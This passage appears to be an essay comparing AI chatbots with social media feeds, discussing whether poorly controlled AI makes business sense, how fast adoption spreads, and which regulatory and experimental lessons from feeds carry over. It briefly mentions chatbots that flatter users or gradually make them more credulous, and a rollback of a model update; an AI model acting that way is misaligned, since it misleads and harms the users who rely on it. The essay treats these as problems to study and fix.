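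*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense. It argues that companies in a race will accept errors to move faster. Feeds suggest another objection, that a poorly controlled product can still be very profitable if its errors harm other people rather than its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is much stronger for an AI system that loses its owner's money than for a chatbot that gradually makes its users more credulous.

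The reply also argues that AI is spreading as fast as social media, which took years, rather than at the pace of older technologies, which took decades. That seems right for chatbots, because one person can start using one without any change to an organization. A hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs has much more to do first. People may therefore have the least time to adapt to personal and emotional uses of AI, which are also the most similar to feeds.

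### Which lessons carry over

MIT Technology Review's *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI* argues that the lessons of social media's unregulated growth apply directly to AI companies. The optimistic lesson is that people inside the companies can find faults early if someone asks them to look, and an owner willing to act can fix a specific fault quickly. OpenAI's rollback and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra both fit this pattern.

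Rules can also take account of competition. Meta's time limit for teenagers will become stricter if its main competitors accept equivalent rules. AI developers could make similar promises, such as testing each model for longer before release if their competitors do the same. A company that makes such a promise gives up little until its competitors agree, and makes it easier for them to do so.

The pessimistic lesson is that repairs to one system may not help with the next. One participant in the 2022 discussion imagined a developer who makes a self-driving car behave acceptably by adding 1,001 ad hoc patches, none of which applies to anything else. Many repairs to feeds were similarly specific. Removing the weight on angry reactions reduced misinformation on Facebook, but a chatbot's developer can learn almost nothing from that change about how to prevent flattery.

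Recognizing a problem is also much easier than developing reliable ways to prevent it. Another participant noted that concern about bias in machine learning had become widespread within about five years but had produced nothing like the universal, legally required standards for building bridges. People have been concerned about feeds for longer, and there is still no agreed test of whether a feed is good for its users.

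The most useful method to borrow from feeds is probably the long-running experiment, in which a company keeps some users on an older version and compares the groups after months or years. A chatbot company could ask both groups whether they regret decisions they made with the model's help, and test whether their beliefs have become more accurate. But frequent model updates make this harder. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. At that rate, an experiment as long as Facebook's two-year test would span about ten updates, and by the end few people would still be using the version it was meant to evaluate.
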